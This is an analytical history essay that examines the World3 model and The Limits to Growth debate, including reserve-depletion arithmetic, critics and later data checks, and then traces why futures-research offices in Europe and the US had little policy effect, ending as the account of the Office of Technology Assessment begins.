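Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the dates vague so that readers would focus only on the shapes of the curves. They also warned that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ended, because they couldn't tell how people would behave in a collapse. Their main conclusion was that if the trends in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, growth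 would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline.

*The Limits to Growth* did not always avoid forecasts. It said that, without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which is a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2072. It also projected a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same, but population growth slowed and rising crop yields reduced the land needed per person. A columnist in *American Scientist* concludes that the model was more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument, because its makers disclaimed prediction while offering it as a guide to policy.

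The supposed prediction of exhaustion by 2000 comes from a table of reserves in an early chapter. One column shows how long *known* reserves would last if use kept growing: 9 years for gold, 15 for tin, 20 for petroleum and 21 for copper. Counted from 1972, those figures put the end of gold in 1981 and the end of petroleum in 1992. The next column repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves and gives 29 years for gold and 50 for petroleum. Turner complains that critics who quote the table usually leave that column out.

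### The arithmetic of reserves

Suppose that the world currently uses an amount *C* of a mineral each year and has known reserves of *sC*, enough for *s* years at that rate. If use grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *T* years is *C*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The reserves run out when this equals *sC*, which gives

*T* = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*.

Chromium had one of the longest reserve lives in the table. Known reserves were 775 million tonnes and mines produced 1.85 million a year, so *s* was about 420 years. Use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year, so *rs* is 0.026 × 420 = 10.92, and the reserves last ln(11.92)/0.026, or about 95 years. Five times the reserves last 154 years, not five times 95. Once reserves are large, each doubling adds only about 27 years, the time that use takes to double. (The table contains at least one slip: it gives mercury 13 years whether or not use grows, where the formula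 gives 11 for growing use.)

Similar arithmetic underlies the standard run. A supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use lasts only about 60 years, until about 2030, if use grows by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the supply adds only 16 years. This estimate is rough because resource use in World3 doesn't grow at a steady rate, but it shows why the doubled-resources run gained so little time.

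Reserves, however, are only the part of a mineral that companies have found and can extract at a profit with present techniques. They grow as companies explore and as techniques improve. Suppose that each year these additions come to a fraction *g* of the remaining reserves. The formula keeps its shape, with *r* − *g* in place of *r*:

*T* = ln((*r* − *g*)*s* + 1)/(*r* − *g*).

For chromium the results are:

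| Yearly additions to reserves | Life of the reserves |
|---|---|
| None | 95 years |
| 1 per cent | 128 years |
| 2 per cent | 210 years |
| 2.6 per cent, the same as the growth in use | 420 years |
| 2.84 per cent or more | They never run out |

How long a resource lasts therefore depends on whether additions to reserves keep up with use, which the formula can't determine. For copper, they more than kept up. *The Limits to Growth* calculated that copper would last 36 years at constant use, 21 with growing use, and 48 with growing use and five times the reserves. All three periods have now passed, and known reserves are about three times what they were in 1970, even after half a century of mining. Use also grew by roughly 2 per cent a year, not the 4.6 per cent assumed in the book's table.

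Additions to reserves can't continue forever, because the earth's crust is finite. Meadows and colleagues knew that their formula simplified the real process, and they built a more detailed model of a mineral like chromium, in which the price rises as ore gets poorer, and buyers switch to other metals. In that model the mineral lasted 125 years, or 145 if reserves doubled. They concluded that most important minerals would be extremely costly in a hundred years if use kept growing. That date is still more than four decades away, but copper's record so far is evidence against the prediction. The formula shows why 420 years of chromium is less reassuring than it sounds, but it is a poor guide to when a mineral will run out.

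### The critics and the replies

Three economists, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), reviewed the book in the New York Times a month after its launch. They objected that the team had let demand keep compounding but allowed technology only a few one-off improvements. Reserves and crop yields could double once, and pollution could fall by three quarters. Compounding demand must eventually exceed any fixed limit, so the assumptions guaranteed the result. The reviewers also pointed out that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce in a real economy, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or find substitutes, and companies look for more.

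The review had faults of its own. The reviewers wrote that every simulation ends in collapse, which is untrue of the stabilised runs. They also thought that nuclear fusion would probably be supplying energy within fifty years, the same mistake the RAND panel had made. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) accuses them of claiming that the book predicted the depletion of many resources by about 1990, but they wrote "within 40 years", which would be about 2012.

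Turner answers the objection about prices by saying that the team fitted World3 to how economies had actually responded to scarcity, so the model includes the effects of prices without including prices themselves. This is a reasonable simplification, but the team fitted the model to the years 1900 to 1970. In the standard run, 95 per cent of the resources are still in the ground in 1970, so the team had little evidence of how a whole economy responds to a severe shortage.

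The longest critique, published in 1973 and known outside Britain as *Models of Doom*, came from thirteen researchers at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, reconstructs their argument with some sympathy for the MIT side. Two of the researchers, Cole and Curnow, held that there was no firm evidence for how pollution affects farming, so any curve the MIT team drew was arbitrary. The group also replaced the model's one-off steps with steady technical progress, and enough of it in every sector postponed the collapse indefinitely. In the reserve formula, this meant making *g* at least as large as *r*.

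The MIT team replied that adding "exponential technologies" naturally makes exponential growth possible. They saw technology as uneven and slow to spread, and as something societies have to decide to develop, whereas they said the Sussex group had treated it as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". They also denied having left technology out, since even the standard run includes better health care, birth control and crop yields.

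Both sides had largely assumed their conclusions. World3 collapses if technology improves in a few steps, but growth continues if it improves at a compound rate. Only evidence about actual rates of improvement could decide between them, and that evidence differs from one problem to another. Meadows and colleagues thought that cutting pollution per unit of output by more than three-quarters was probably unrealistic, because costs rise steeply as the cuts get deeper. In their example of an American city, raising the cut in sulphur dioxide from 42 to 48 per cent, along with a slightly larger cut in soot, increased the projected cost from $7.5 million to $26 million. American emissions of sulphur dioxide have since fallen by more than 90 per cent, while the economy has grown several times over. But world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have more than doubled since 1970.

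The Sussex group also ran World3 backwards in time, and it failed to reproduce the past. Turner calls this test unnecessary, and he is right. A cup of tea ends up at room temperature whether it started at 80 degrees or 90, so small errors shrink when a model of cooling is run forwards. They grow when it is run backwards, and an error of a tenth of a degree in the final reading can put the calculated starting temperature far off. Many processes in World3 behave this way, including the wearing out of machines and the absorption of pollution. But the model's good fit to the years 1900 to 1970 is not evidence for it, because the team had adjusted it to fit them.

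A test of the model's sensitivity was more damaging. In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three numbers in the industrial sector by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards and got very different curves. When Turner repeated the exercise, the collapse still came, but later, after output per person had stayed level for decades. This supports the team's belief that the structure of the feedback loops matters more than the exact numbers. But a 10 per cent error in three of more than 400 numbers can delay the downturn by a generation, so a government could not use such a model to decide when to act.

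In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier version of the model in an article with "measurement without data" in its title. He argued that an inaccurate model isn't necessarily better than the ideas people already have, and that it mainly produces "a spurious and misleading precision". The team argued that officials will base their decisions on some model in any case, usually an unwritten one, and that a written model lets other people find its mistakes. In their reply to the Sussex group, which MacNeil quotes, they accused their critics of attacking "the straw man of perfection".

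Clearly stated assumptions make a model worth publishing, but they don't make its results credible. Forrester told a congressional committee that governments should reduce investment in industry and food production to slow population growth, and advice that painful needs better support than clearly stated guesses.

### Checking the model against events

In 2008 Turner, a researcher at the Australian government's science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original World3 runs (standard, comprehensive technology and stabilised world). The data covered population, birth and death rates, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution. For each variable he measured the typical gap between the data and the run, as a percentage of the average value in the data. For the standard run the gap was below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate. Food per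 person in 2000 was within about 5 per cent of the run, and industrial output per person within 15 per cent. The other two runs fitted much worse. The stabilised world run, for example, had about 25 per cent fewer people than the real world.

The standard run came close to the actual world population for 2000, although, as Turner notes, this was because its errors in the birth rate and the death rate cancelled out. It still did better than two other estimates. RAND's experts had guessed about a billion too low, and Meadows and colleagues wrote of 7 billion, almost a billion too high, when they extended the trend. William Page of the Sussex group had expected the MIT team's population figures to prove too low.

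The comparison can't show that a collapse is coming, since every run still shows growth in 2000. The runs that fitted badly assumed that the world adopted sweeping new policies in 1975, which we already knew it hadn't. The standard run fitted well partly because it continues the trends of 1970, most of which did continue. Turner reasonably replies that the sectors of World3 affect one another, so a serious mistake in one would probably have caused errors in the others. He accepts that this isn't full confirmation.

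The comparison is weakest on resources and pollution, the variables that bring on collapse in the model. Nobody knows how much fuel and ore the earth originally held. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy, with a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000. By these estimates, 76 or 91 per cent was left in 2000. All three runs fall between the two, so the data don't show which run fits best. In World3, extraction costs start to rise steeply only when about half the resources are gone, so nothing before 2000 tested the curve that produces the collapse.

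Turner measured pollution as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in excess of 300 parts per million. By 2000 this was 2.7 times its 1970 level, against slightly more than three times in the standard run. Carbon dioxide is a sensible choice because it lasts a long time and spreads round the world. But World3's pollution poisons people and crops, and at 40 times the 1970 level it shortens life by only 10 per cent. Carbon dioxide does its harm by changing the climate, so similar amounts are weak evidence of similar effects.

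Turner extended the data to 2010 in his 2014 article and again found that they followed the standard run. In that run, industrial output per person begins to fall sharply in about 2015, the death rate rises from 2020, and population falls by about half a billion a decade from 2030. Turner went much further this time, suggesting that expensive oil had helped cause the 2008 financial crisis and that the crisis might be an early sign of this decline. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, pointed out that 2015 was only months away, and reposted his article in September 2015 so that readers could reopen the question.

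The decline did not begin in 2015. World industrial output per person kept rising, except in the first year of the Covid pandemic. Death rates rose in 2020 and 2021, but because of the virus, and then fell again. Supporters of the model can reply that Meadows and colleagues had called the exact timing meaningless. But anyone who excuses a ten-year miss on those grounds can't treat the model's close fit over thirty years as strong evidence for it.

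Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) added the doubled-resources run to the comparison. The data were closest to that run and the comprehensive technology run, rather than the standard run that Turner had favoured. In both, industry, food and welfare stop growing within about a decade, but only the doubled-resources run ends in a collapse, caused by pollution. The two runs had barely diverged when Herrington compared them, so data that fit one will fit the other almost as well.

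*Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, adjusted 35 of the numbers in a later version of World3 to match eight series of real data as closely as possible, instead of asking which old run fitted best. The new version still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This supports the model less than it seems to, because a model with 35 numbers to adjust can be expected to fit eight fairly smooth curves. The collapse comes from features that the recalibration left in place, above all a stock of resources that can only shrink and takes ever more capital to extract.

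The predicted dates of decline have shifted. The 1972 reviewers read the standard run as showing income per person falling from around 2020, Turner put the industrial downturn in 2015, and an article on the website Resilience puts it in the mid-2020s. A better test would be to choose in advance a measurement that would occur only in a collapsing run. The share of the world's capital that goes into mining and drilling is an obvious candidate, since it must rise from about a twentieth to more than half for the model to collapse.

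### The general warning

The warning doesn't depend on World3. Nobody in the debate seriously thought the use of physical things could grow for ever. Christopher Freeman, who introduced the Sussex critique, said only that the physical constraints were less pressing than the MIT team believed. The two sides disagreed about how soon the limits would matter and whether growth itself had to stop.

The Limits to Growth warned about when the world would reach its limits if growth trends "continue unchanged", and that condition has partly failed. Population was growing by about 2 per cent a year when the book came out and now grows by less than 1 per cent, and demand for many metals has grown more slowly than the team assumed. Because trends changed, events can't refute the warning, but they do count against the team's belief that growth would stay exponential until governments deliberately restrained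 it. Births fell in most countries as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved. World3 includes an effect of this kind, but in the standard run it is too weak and too slow to prevent the overshoot.

The book's argument about delay has held up best. If people start controlling a pollutant only when they see the damage, the damage will keep growing for years. Meadows and colleagues gave carbon dioxide as one example when few people outside science had heard of the problem. They estimated that its concentration in the atmosphere was rising by about 0.2 per cent a year, and hoped that nuclear power would end the rise "before it has had any measurable ecological or climatological effect". The concentration now rises about three times as fast, and the effects are easy to measure.

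Whether this means that economic growth has to stop is a separate question. The New York Times reviewers thought it would be simpler to attack pollution directly, since a society unwilling to fit filters to its chimneys was unlikely to shut its factories. The record on sulphur dioxide supports their view. But MacNeil cites work by Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, who found no evidence that the world can cut its total use of resources while its economy keeps growing. Avoiding collapse does not require cutting total resource use, because some resources are plentiful and some pollutants do little harm. Total carbon dioxide emissions do have to fall, however, since warming continues until net emissions reach about zero. Several rich countries have reduced their emissions while their economies grew, but the world as a whole has not yet done so for any length of time.

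## Why did futures research change debate more than policy?

Millions of people bought *The Limits to Growth*, but no government adopted its main recommendation, an end to the growth of population and industrial capital. Several governments opened offices to study the future, and by the mid-1990s most of these had closed or lost their connection to anyone in power. Governments rejected zero growth because of economic crisis, and some of the offices closed when they did because the political mood had changed. But most of the offices had little effect on policy even in their best years, because policymakers didn't have to wait for their work or respond to it.

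### The Club of Rome's strategy

The Club of Rome had influential members but no voters and no official standing, so it had to rely on persuasion. It admitted new members only by invitation and described itself as non-political. But Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, finds a political programme in Peccei's writings, which called for "world planning" done mostly by the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

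Hasan Ozbekhan, a systems theorist, wrote the Club's original proposal. According to Andersson's *The future of the Western world* (2019), he thought the solution was a change of values in the rich countries. The Club's Executive Committee found the proposal too complex and too slow, and turned to Jay Forrester at MIT for a computer model instead. This more or less restricted the project to things a computer could count, which left out the values and institutions that the Club most wanted to change.

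In return the Club got a short, readable book with striking graphs. Meadows and colleagues denied making predictions, but wrote that the implications of their assumptions "can be traced without error by a computer". That is true of any arithmetic and doesn't show whether the assumptions are right. Robert Jungk, the critic of American forecasters, welcomed the model but complained that the book relied on the computer as "a well-nigh infallible oracle".

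*The Limits to Growth* came out in March 1972 and eventually appeared in more than thirty languages. Within eighteen months it was the subject of at least twenty television programmes and fifty conferences. The Club of Rome has put total sales at about 12 million and one historian at 10 million, though both figures probably include many later years. Dennis Meadows counted two and a half million by the autumn of 1973, which was already very high for a book about a computer model.

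The Club hoped to reach governments through the public, but in Britain its argument reached the government first. In July 1971 Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to Edward Heath's government, called Forrester's approach "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory". Cottrell invited Meadows to London, and the government set up a committee of officials from several ministries to study world trends. The officials worried about population growth in poor countries and about Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. They did not question economic growth, and they turned the Club's warning about it into a problem of securing supplies.

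### West Germany and Britain

Seefried's study of the book's reception shows how people with very different politics used it to support what they already believed. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of the West German parliament, wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to control births and restrict consumption. In Britain the magazine *The Ecologist* used the MIT team's arguments in its *Blueprint for Survival* (January 1972), which called for small self-sufficient communities under a state that would also control population. Gruhl later helped found the West German Greens, and the *Blueprint* led to the People Party, the forerunner of Britain's Green Party. The People Party never won over the main British environmental groups, which did not want to abandon industrial society.

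Larger parties took a milder idea from the debate, "qualitative growth", meaning growth that does less damage and improves people's lives in ways other than consumption. Richard von Weizsäcker, a leading Christian Democrat, told the party in 1972 that growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable". The Social Democrats put "quality of life" in the title of their election manifesto that year. Their leader, Chancellor Willy Brandt, thought the slogan of zero growth mocked people living in poverty. This vocabulary let politicians accept much of the criticism without giving up growth. Alexander King, one of the Club's founders, took the same position in 1972, arguing that giving up growth altogether was not feasible because jobs depended on industry, and that the aim should be to change the nature of growth.

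British politicians paid less attention to this. The Labour Party and the unions were fighting over pay and labour law, and their main concern since 1945 had been to avoid unemployment. British economists were also harsher. Wilfred Beckerman called *The Limits to Growth* "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense".

The oil crisis that began in October 1973 at first seemed to prove *The Limits to Growth* right. Then output fell and unemployment rose, and people could see what an economy without growth was like. By 1974–75 some West German politicians were treating environmental policy as a brake on recovery. Judging the book by the recession was a little unfair, because Meadows and colleagues had recommended a gradual, planned end to growth. But they had not explained how a country would keep its people employed during the change.

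### The objection from poor countries

If the world economy stops growing, poor countries can get richer only if rich ones get poorer. The average income in the MIT team's stabilised world was half the American one, so Americans would have to give up half their income for everybody to receive the average. If they kept it all, most other people would have to stay below the average. Meadows and colleagues answered that growth as it was actually happening widened the gap between rich and poor. But their model treated the world as a single country, so it could not show who would gain or lose.

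Left-wing critics in West Germany pointed out that a club of industrialists could afford to question growth. The Sussex researchers who had criticised the model held that there would be no fair distribution without growth. The most thorough reply came from a group at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina, who thought that a call for zero growth would fix Western domination in place. They published a world model of their own in 1976, as *Catastrophe or New Society?*

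The MIT team had asked what would happen if people went on behaving as they did. The Bariloche group started from the goal of enough food, housing and education for everybody, and used a computer to work out how each region could divide its labour and capital to reach it. The group thought that the obstacles were political, and that for much of humanity the catastrophe had already arrived. Its work is a good reply to the claim that the earth's limits make poverty unavoidable. It is a weaker guide to policy, because the group assumed a planned and far more equal world and could not use the computer to work out how to get there.

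The governments of developing countries, organised in the Group of 77, were making similar demands. They wanted control over their own raw materials and a quarter of the world's manufacturing. In 1974 they used their majority in the United Nations General Assembly to pass a declaration on a New International Economic Order.

The Club of Rome changed its position within four years. Its first report, in 1972, had modeled the world as a single unit. Its second, *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), by the systems scientists Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, divided the world into regions and recommended "organic" growth, which levels off, instead of no growth. In 1976 a third group, under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, proposed that poor countries should control their own natural resources and that the oil exporters should have a new role in the world's financial institutions. These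 proposals answered the Club's critics better, but they took it into a dispute between governments, where a computer model carried much less authority.

### The OECD's rival picture

The OECD had in a sense produced the Club of Rome, since King directed its science policy. But the OECD's economists re-examined the book's forecasts in 1972 and 1973, and in internal papers they dismissed the Club as "prophetic seers". In May 1975 the ministers of the member countries declared that only continued growth could satisfy people's rising expectations. At the same meeting, at Japan's request, they set up Interfutures, a research project on relations between the industrial and the developing countries.

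Andersson, who worked through the project's archive, argues that the ministers created the project to draw up an alternative to two radical pictures of the future, the New International Economic Order and *The Limits to Growth*. The evidence is better for the New International Economic Order. The project's official title referred to "harmony with the developing world", and a line in an early draft about the poor countries reads "their problems are not ours". For *The Limits to Growth*, Andersson relies on the ministers' statement about growth and on later remarks by the project's director, Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer and consultant. In 1981 Lesourne told a television audience that "a ton of concrete called 'limits'" was blocking the future. The project certainly attacked both pictures, whatever the ministers had intended.

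Lesourne had a team of forty consultants, including Daniel Bell, and money from the Toyota Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the German Marshall Fund. The team spent its first years evaluating and rejecting the existing world models. It concluded that physical limits hardly mattered, and that governments could deal with pollution across borders for about 1 per cent of national income. It thought the real dangers to growth were political, because people in rich countries were questioning profit and asking the state for more protection, while poor countries wanted a larger share of industry.

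From 1977 the team wrote scenarios. In one, growth stays high, social peace returns to the West and poor countries find new export markets. In another, growth is low and unrest spreads. In a third, the West shuts out imports and ends up in open confrontation with the developing world. Bertrand de Jouvenel had wanted people to see several futures so they could choose between them, but one attractive scenario and two frightening ones gave readers little choice. The team was fairly open about this, writing that governments would find long-term policies easier to carry out if they could lead the public to share "a constructive vision of the future".

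Some member governments at first distrusted Interfutures' long time horizon, and several preferred Tinbergen's proposals. Many also resisted the economic reforms the project favoured, such as more flexible labour markets and a smaller public sector, until oil prices jumped again in 1979. The OECD then made these reforms its standard advice and used the project's material in talks with developing countries. Interfutures probably deserves only part of the credit, because a second OECD group, of economists under Paul McCracken, was recommending much the same, as were the politicians who won the British and American elections of 1979 and 1980. Still, its ideas reached policy even though it had no legal force. It had an advantage over the Club because it worked for the finance and trade ministries that would carry out the policy, and it recommended reforms that many of them were already considering.

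### Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies

Sweden put futures research closer to the centre of government than any other Western country. Andersson (2006), in *Choosing Futures*, traces this to a dispute in 1967, when the academy of engineering sciences proposed an institute and critics replied that the plan served industry and defence. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic prime minister, took up the idea in 1971 and asked Alva Myrdal, the minister responsible for disarmament, to lead a working group. Palme wanted an alternative to "evil futurology", which for some Swedes included the Club of Rome. Hans Palmstierna, one of the country's first environmentalists, privately described the Club's representatives as "sophisticated" neofascists.

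Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies opened in 1973 in the prime minister's office. Its staff were supposed to help ministers plan and to stimulate public debate. *Framtidens fragmentering* (Haikola, 2023), a history of the Secretariat, shows that they were much better at stimulating debate. In 1975 Göran Bäckstrand and Lars Ingelstam's essay *How much is enough?* proposed that the government use laws and taxes to cut Swedish consumption of key resources drastically, as an example to other rich countries. Newspapers argued about the proposal at length, with more sympathy than earlier historians had noticed, but the government did not adopt it.

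The Secretariat's energy study had better timing because it addressed a decision that Sweden was going to make. It described two possible futures, "Solar Sweden" and "Uranium Sweden", and the technology and political organisation each would require. Swedes were already arguing about nuclear power, and they held a referendum on it in 1980. Opponents of nuclear power adopted Solar Sweden but changed it. The researchers had imagined a large reform programme directed by the state, while campaigners described a country of small, self-governing communities. After the referendum, Sweden slowed its nuclear programme and put money into renewable energy. The study was one of many contributions to the debate, so nobody can say how much it affected the outcome.

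In 1980 the government moved the Secretariat to a research council, which ended its connection with political planning. A few years later the Secretariat became an independent Institute for Futures Studies, which still exists. Haikola doubts that the years inside government had any lasting effect on politics. Two official inquiries in the 2000s recommended that the government and parliament strengthen their long-term thinking, and neither mentioned that Sweden had already tried to do so.

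The Social Democrats' loss of power in 1976 is only part of the explanation. The researchers were also losing faith in planning, which put them in an awkward position because the government had set up their office to help it plan. In the early 1970s they wrote as if Sweden could choose its own future and help to shape the world's. By about 1980 they were writing about how the country might adapt to an international economy it could not control, and some were attacking the welfare state as too large and bureaucratic. One study imagined moving care work out of the public sector and into a system of compulsory unpaid labour, which started a debate in 1982 about whether Sweden was totalitarian.

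West German futures researchers depended on the same enthusiasm for planning, which faded in Brandt's party in the early 1970s, partly for lack of money. Seefried finds that the quarrel over *The Limits to Growth* hastened doubts about the whole field. Institutes also depended on individuals. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker founded the Max Planck Institute at Starnberg in 1970 to study the long-term dangers of a scientific and technical world. When he retired in 1980, the Max Planck Society chose not to continue his half of the institute's work.

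### Foresight in Congress

The US House of Representatives went further on paper than Sweden did. In 1974 it changed its rules to require committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" on the subjects they dealt with. The rule specified no deadline, output or penalty. It was still in force four decades later, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), a memoir by an official who had worked on such legislation.

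Futures research had some effect on Congress at first. William Lanouette reported in the National Journal in July 1978 that the Congressional Research Service had set up a Futures Research Group of five analysts, and that more than half of all congressional offices had sent it requests. Committees had held "foresight" hearings on small business, ageing and water, and in 1977 the group wrote the first forecast of a bill's effects to appear in a committee report, for a bill on generating electricity from industrial steam. But a few committee chairmen wanted reports only on topics they considered important, or kept the reports from their colleagues. Executive branch officials were reluctant to describe the future honestly in case Congress told them to fix it. Nine years after the House adopted its foresight rule, the Congressional Research Service was still looking for ways to put foresight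 into practice, as the title of its 1983 report, *Congressional foresight, history, recent experiences, and implementation strategies*, indicates.

In 1976 Charles Rose, a North Carolina Democrat, founded the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future for members of Congress interested in the subject. Two years later it had 70 members, nearly all from the House, and a staff of four. It published a newsletter and put forecasters in touch with legislators, but did no forecasting itself. It also held a monthly dinner at which thirty or more members listened to people such as Herman Kahn, Margaret Mead and Alvin Toffler. At the June 1978 dinner, Alice Rivlin, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, summed up what sixteen earlier speakers had said about the future and asked, "What do we do?" before bells called the members to the floor to vote on spending.

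Rose had not expected the group to produce many answers, and it produced few. LittleSis' *Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future* (2002), a page on a volunteer-edited website, lists three bills that the group had sponsored by 1983, including one to create a permanent office for long-term planning in the executive branch and another to create a council on population change. None passed. In September 1980 the Clearinghouse asked House committees what they expected their big issues of the 1980s to be, and it took more than two years to collect the replies.

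The sources disagree about how the Clearinghouse ended. LittleSis dates its closure to January 1994, after new rules had cut the staff costs of such groups and barred them from taking private donations. The National Academy of Public Administration's memoir attributes the closure to the Republicans, who took control of Congress a year later. Roll Call's *Caucus Secrets* (2010) confirms that in 1995 the Republicans abolished 28 groups of this legal type, in the same round of cuts as the OTA, and claimed to save $5 million a year. If the earlier date is right, the Clearinghouse closed under a Democratic majority.

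### Global 2000

The most ambitious American attempt began in 1977, when President Carter asked the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department to study the world's population, resources and environment up to 2000. Lanouette learned from a draft that most government departments had forecasters, but policymakers rarely used their findings and departments rarely shared them. The forecasts were reliable enough for short-term domestic questions that fell to a single department, but much worse for international or long-term questions, because departments used conflicting data and assumptions.

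*The Global 2000 Report to the President* came out in July 1980. It projected a more crowded and more polluted world in 2000 if policies did not change, with about 6.35 billion people. The population figure was about 250 million too high, a smaller error than the RAND panel's forecast or the MIT team's extension of the trend. Carter lost the election four months later. The Reagan administration rejected the report and never used it, and in the spring of 1981 it abolished the planning staffs of the civilian departments. The third of the Clearinghouse's failed bills would have made the executive branch follow the report's recommendations. Kahn and the economist Julian Simon edited a rebuttal, *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), which predicted a less polluted world with fewer shortages.

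### Which explanation fits?

Loss of credibility, the explanation economists tend to prefer, does not fit the timing of the government offices. The fiercest reviews of the MIT team's model came out in 1972 and 1973, before the House rule, the Clearinghouse, Interfutures and Global 2000. Critics did badly damage the model's reputation among specialists, and futures research as an academic field never recovered its standing of the early 1970s.

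The economic crisis is a good explanation for why zero growth failed in Western Europe. Governments with rising unemployment would not consider it, and the Club of Rome's own leaders had already backed away from it. The crisis is a weaker explanation for the United States, where Congress was setting up futures groups during the same slump. The evidence that ideology mattered is strongest there. The Reagan administration closed the planning staffs within months because it thought planning was not the government's job. In Sweden, the same turn against planning extended beyond one party, and futures researchers shared it.

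The offices achieved little even while they had allies in power, which neither the crisis nor ideology explains. Vague advice was part of the reason. The Club's Executive Committee recommended "a world forum" of statesmen and scientists and a reform of institutions at every level, proposals that no minister could carry out or be blamed for neglecting. But Bäckstrand and Ingelstam made specific proposals about laws and taxes, and the Swedish government ignored those too.

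Legal power helps, but the House rule shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in the same year. Its staff forecast what a proposed law will cost over several years, although the former official recalls in the National Academy of Public Administration's memoir that nobody called this foresight. Members need the estimate because their budget procedure refers to it, and opponents of a bill can use it against the sponsors. The environmental impact statement, which federal agencies have had to write before major projects since 1970, works in a similar way because people can sue an agency that leaves it out. In both cases the forecast comes at a fixed point in a particular decision, and somebody has a reason to complain if it is missing.

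None of the futures offices had a fixed place in lawmaking. The partial successes also fit this explanation, because Swedes were about to vote on nuclear power and the OECD's members were already deciding how to answer the developing countries. But the pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the Budget Office had an easier subject, since costs over five years are much simpler to estimate than the state of the world in 2000. A futures office with a fixed place in lawmaking might still have produced forecasts too uncertain to use.

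### What lasted

The influence on environmental thought was larger. Seefried credits the debate over *The Limits to Growth* with giving the criticism of growth scientific respectability and a wide audience, and with making people think of the environment as a global matter. "Qualitative growth" entered the language of environmental and development policy, and "sustainability" later replaced it. In 1987 a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. That definition keeps the Club's concern with the long term but drops its demand that growth stop. The quarrel with Bariloche and the Group of 77 also made it hard to discuss the world's environment without discussing poverty.

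Some of what people attribute to *The Limits to Growth* was already under way when it was published. West Germany set up its environment department in 1969–70, and the United Nations decided in 1968 to hold the environment conference that met in Stockholm in June 1972. The book gave people who were already worried about the environment a set of graphs and a widely recognised phrase.

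## How did the Office of Technology Assessment do its work?

Unlike most futures offices, the OTA had its own law, a budget that Congress renewed every year, and readers who had asked for the work. A congressional committee sent it a question, and over a year or two a small team gathered evidence, consulted people who disagreed with one another, and set out options for Congress, usually without recommending one. OTA staff who reviewed this work in 1993 thought that the reports usually explained a problem well, but that many did little to analyse the solutions they listed.

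### The law and the board

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 placed the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. The director was a nonvoting member. When all twelve legislators voted, a majority needed at least one vote from each party, so neither party could run the office alone. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress.

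The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also order one, and so could the director after consulting the board. Any other member of Congress had to persuade a committee to request one. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, an archived description of the office's procedures.

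The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and executive departments had to hand over information on request. These powers addressed the complaint behind the Act, that Congress had to take the executive branch's figures on trust. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also barred the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, so its staff worked mostly from other people's research. An advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, met every six months to review the office's direction. Those two agencies already served Congress, but the GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Assessment and Congress* describes the OTA's work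 as deeper and more technical than theirs.

In the early years, board members had a say in appointing staff and intervened in particular studies. Russell Peterson, the second director, did much to separate the staff from the members' offices. In the 1994 talk *Technology Assessment*, Blair, one of the OTA's assistant directors, called this separation crucial to the office's reputation for objectivity.

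The board still voted on whether to release each report, but it based its vote on whether the staff had followed the proper process, such as considering all the affected interests and getting outside reviews. Blair tells of a board member who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and issued a press release the next day attacking some of its policy options. The arrangement was supposed to let members defend their constituents in this way without blocking reports they disliked.

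Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, its largest budget in cash terms (adjusted for inflation, its budget peaked in 1992). From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143 employees, and temporary specialists brought the total to about 200. Over two decades the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

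Blair put the direct cost of a typical assessment at about $500,000, before overheads. Dividing the whole 1995 budget by the roughly 24 full assessments the office published a year gives nearly $900,000 each, but this is too high because the budget also covered the staff's work testifying at hearings, briefing committees and writing shorter papers.

### From request to report

OTA received many more requests than it could take on. Staff first checked whether they had the people to answer a request and whether more than one party was interested in it. They then put a lot of work into defining the scope of the study, and the director sent a proposal to the board for approval.

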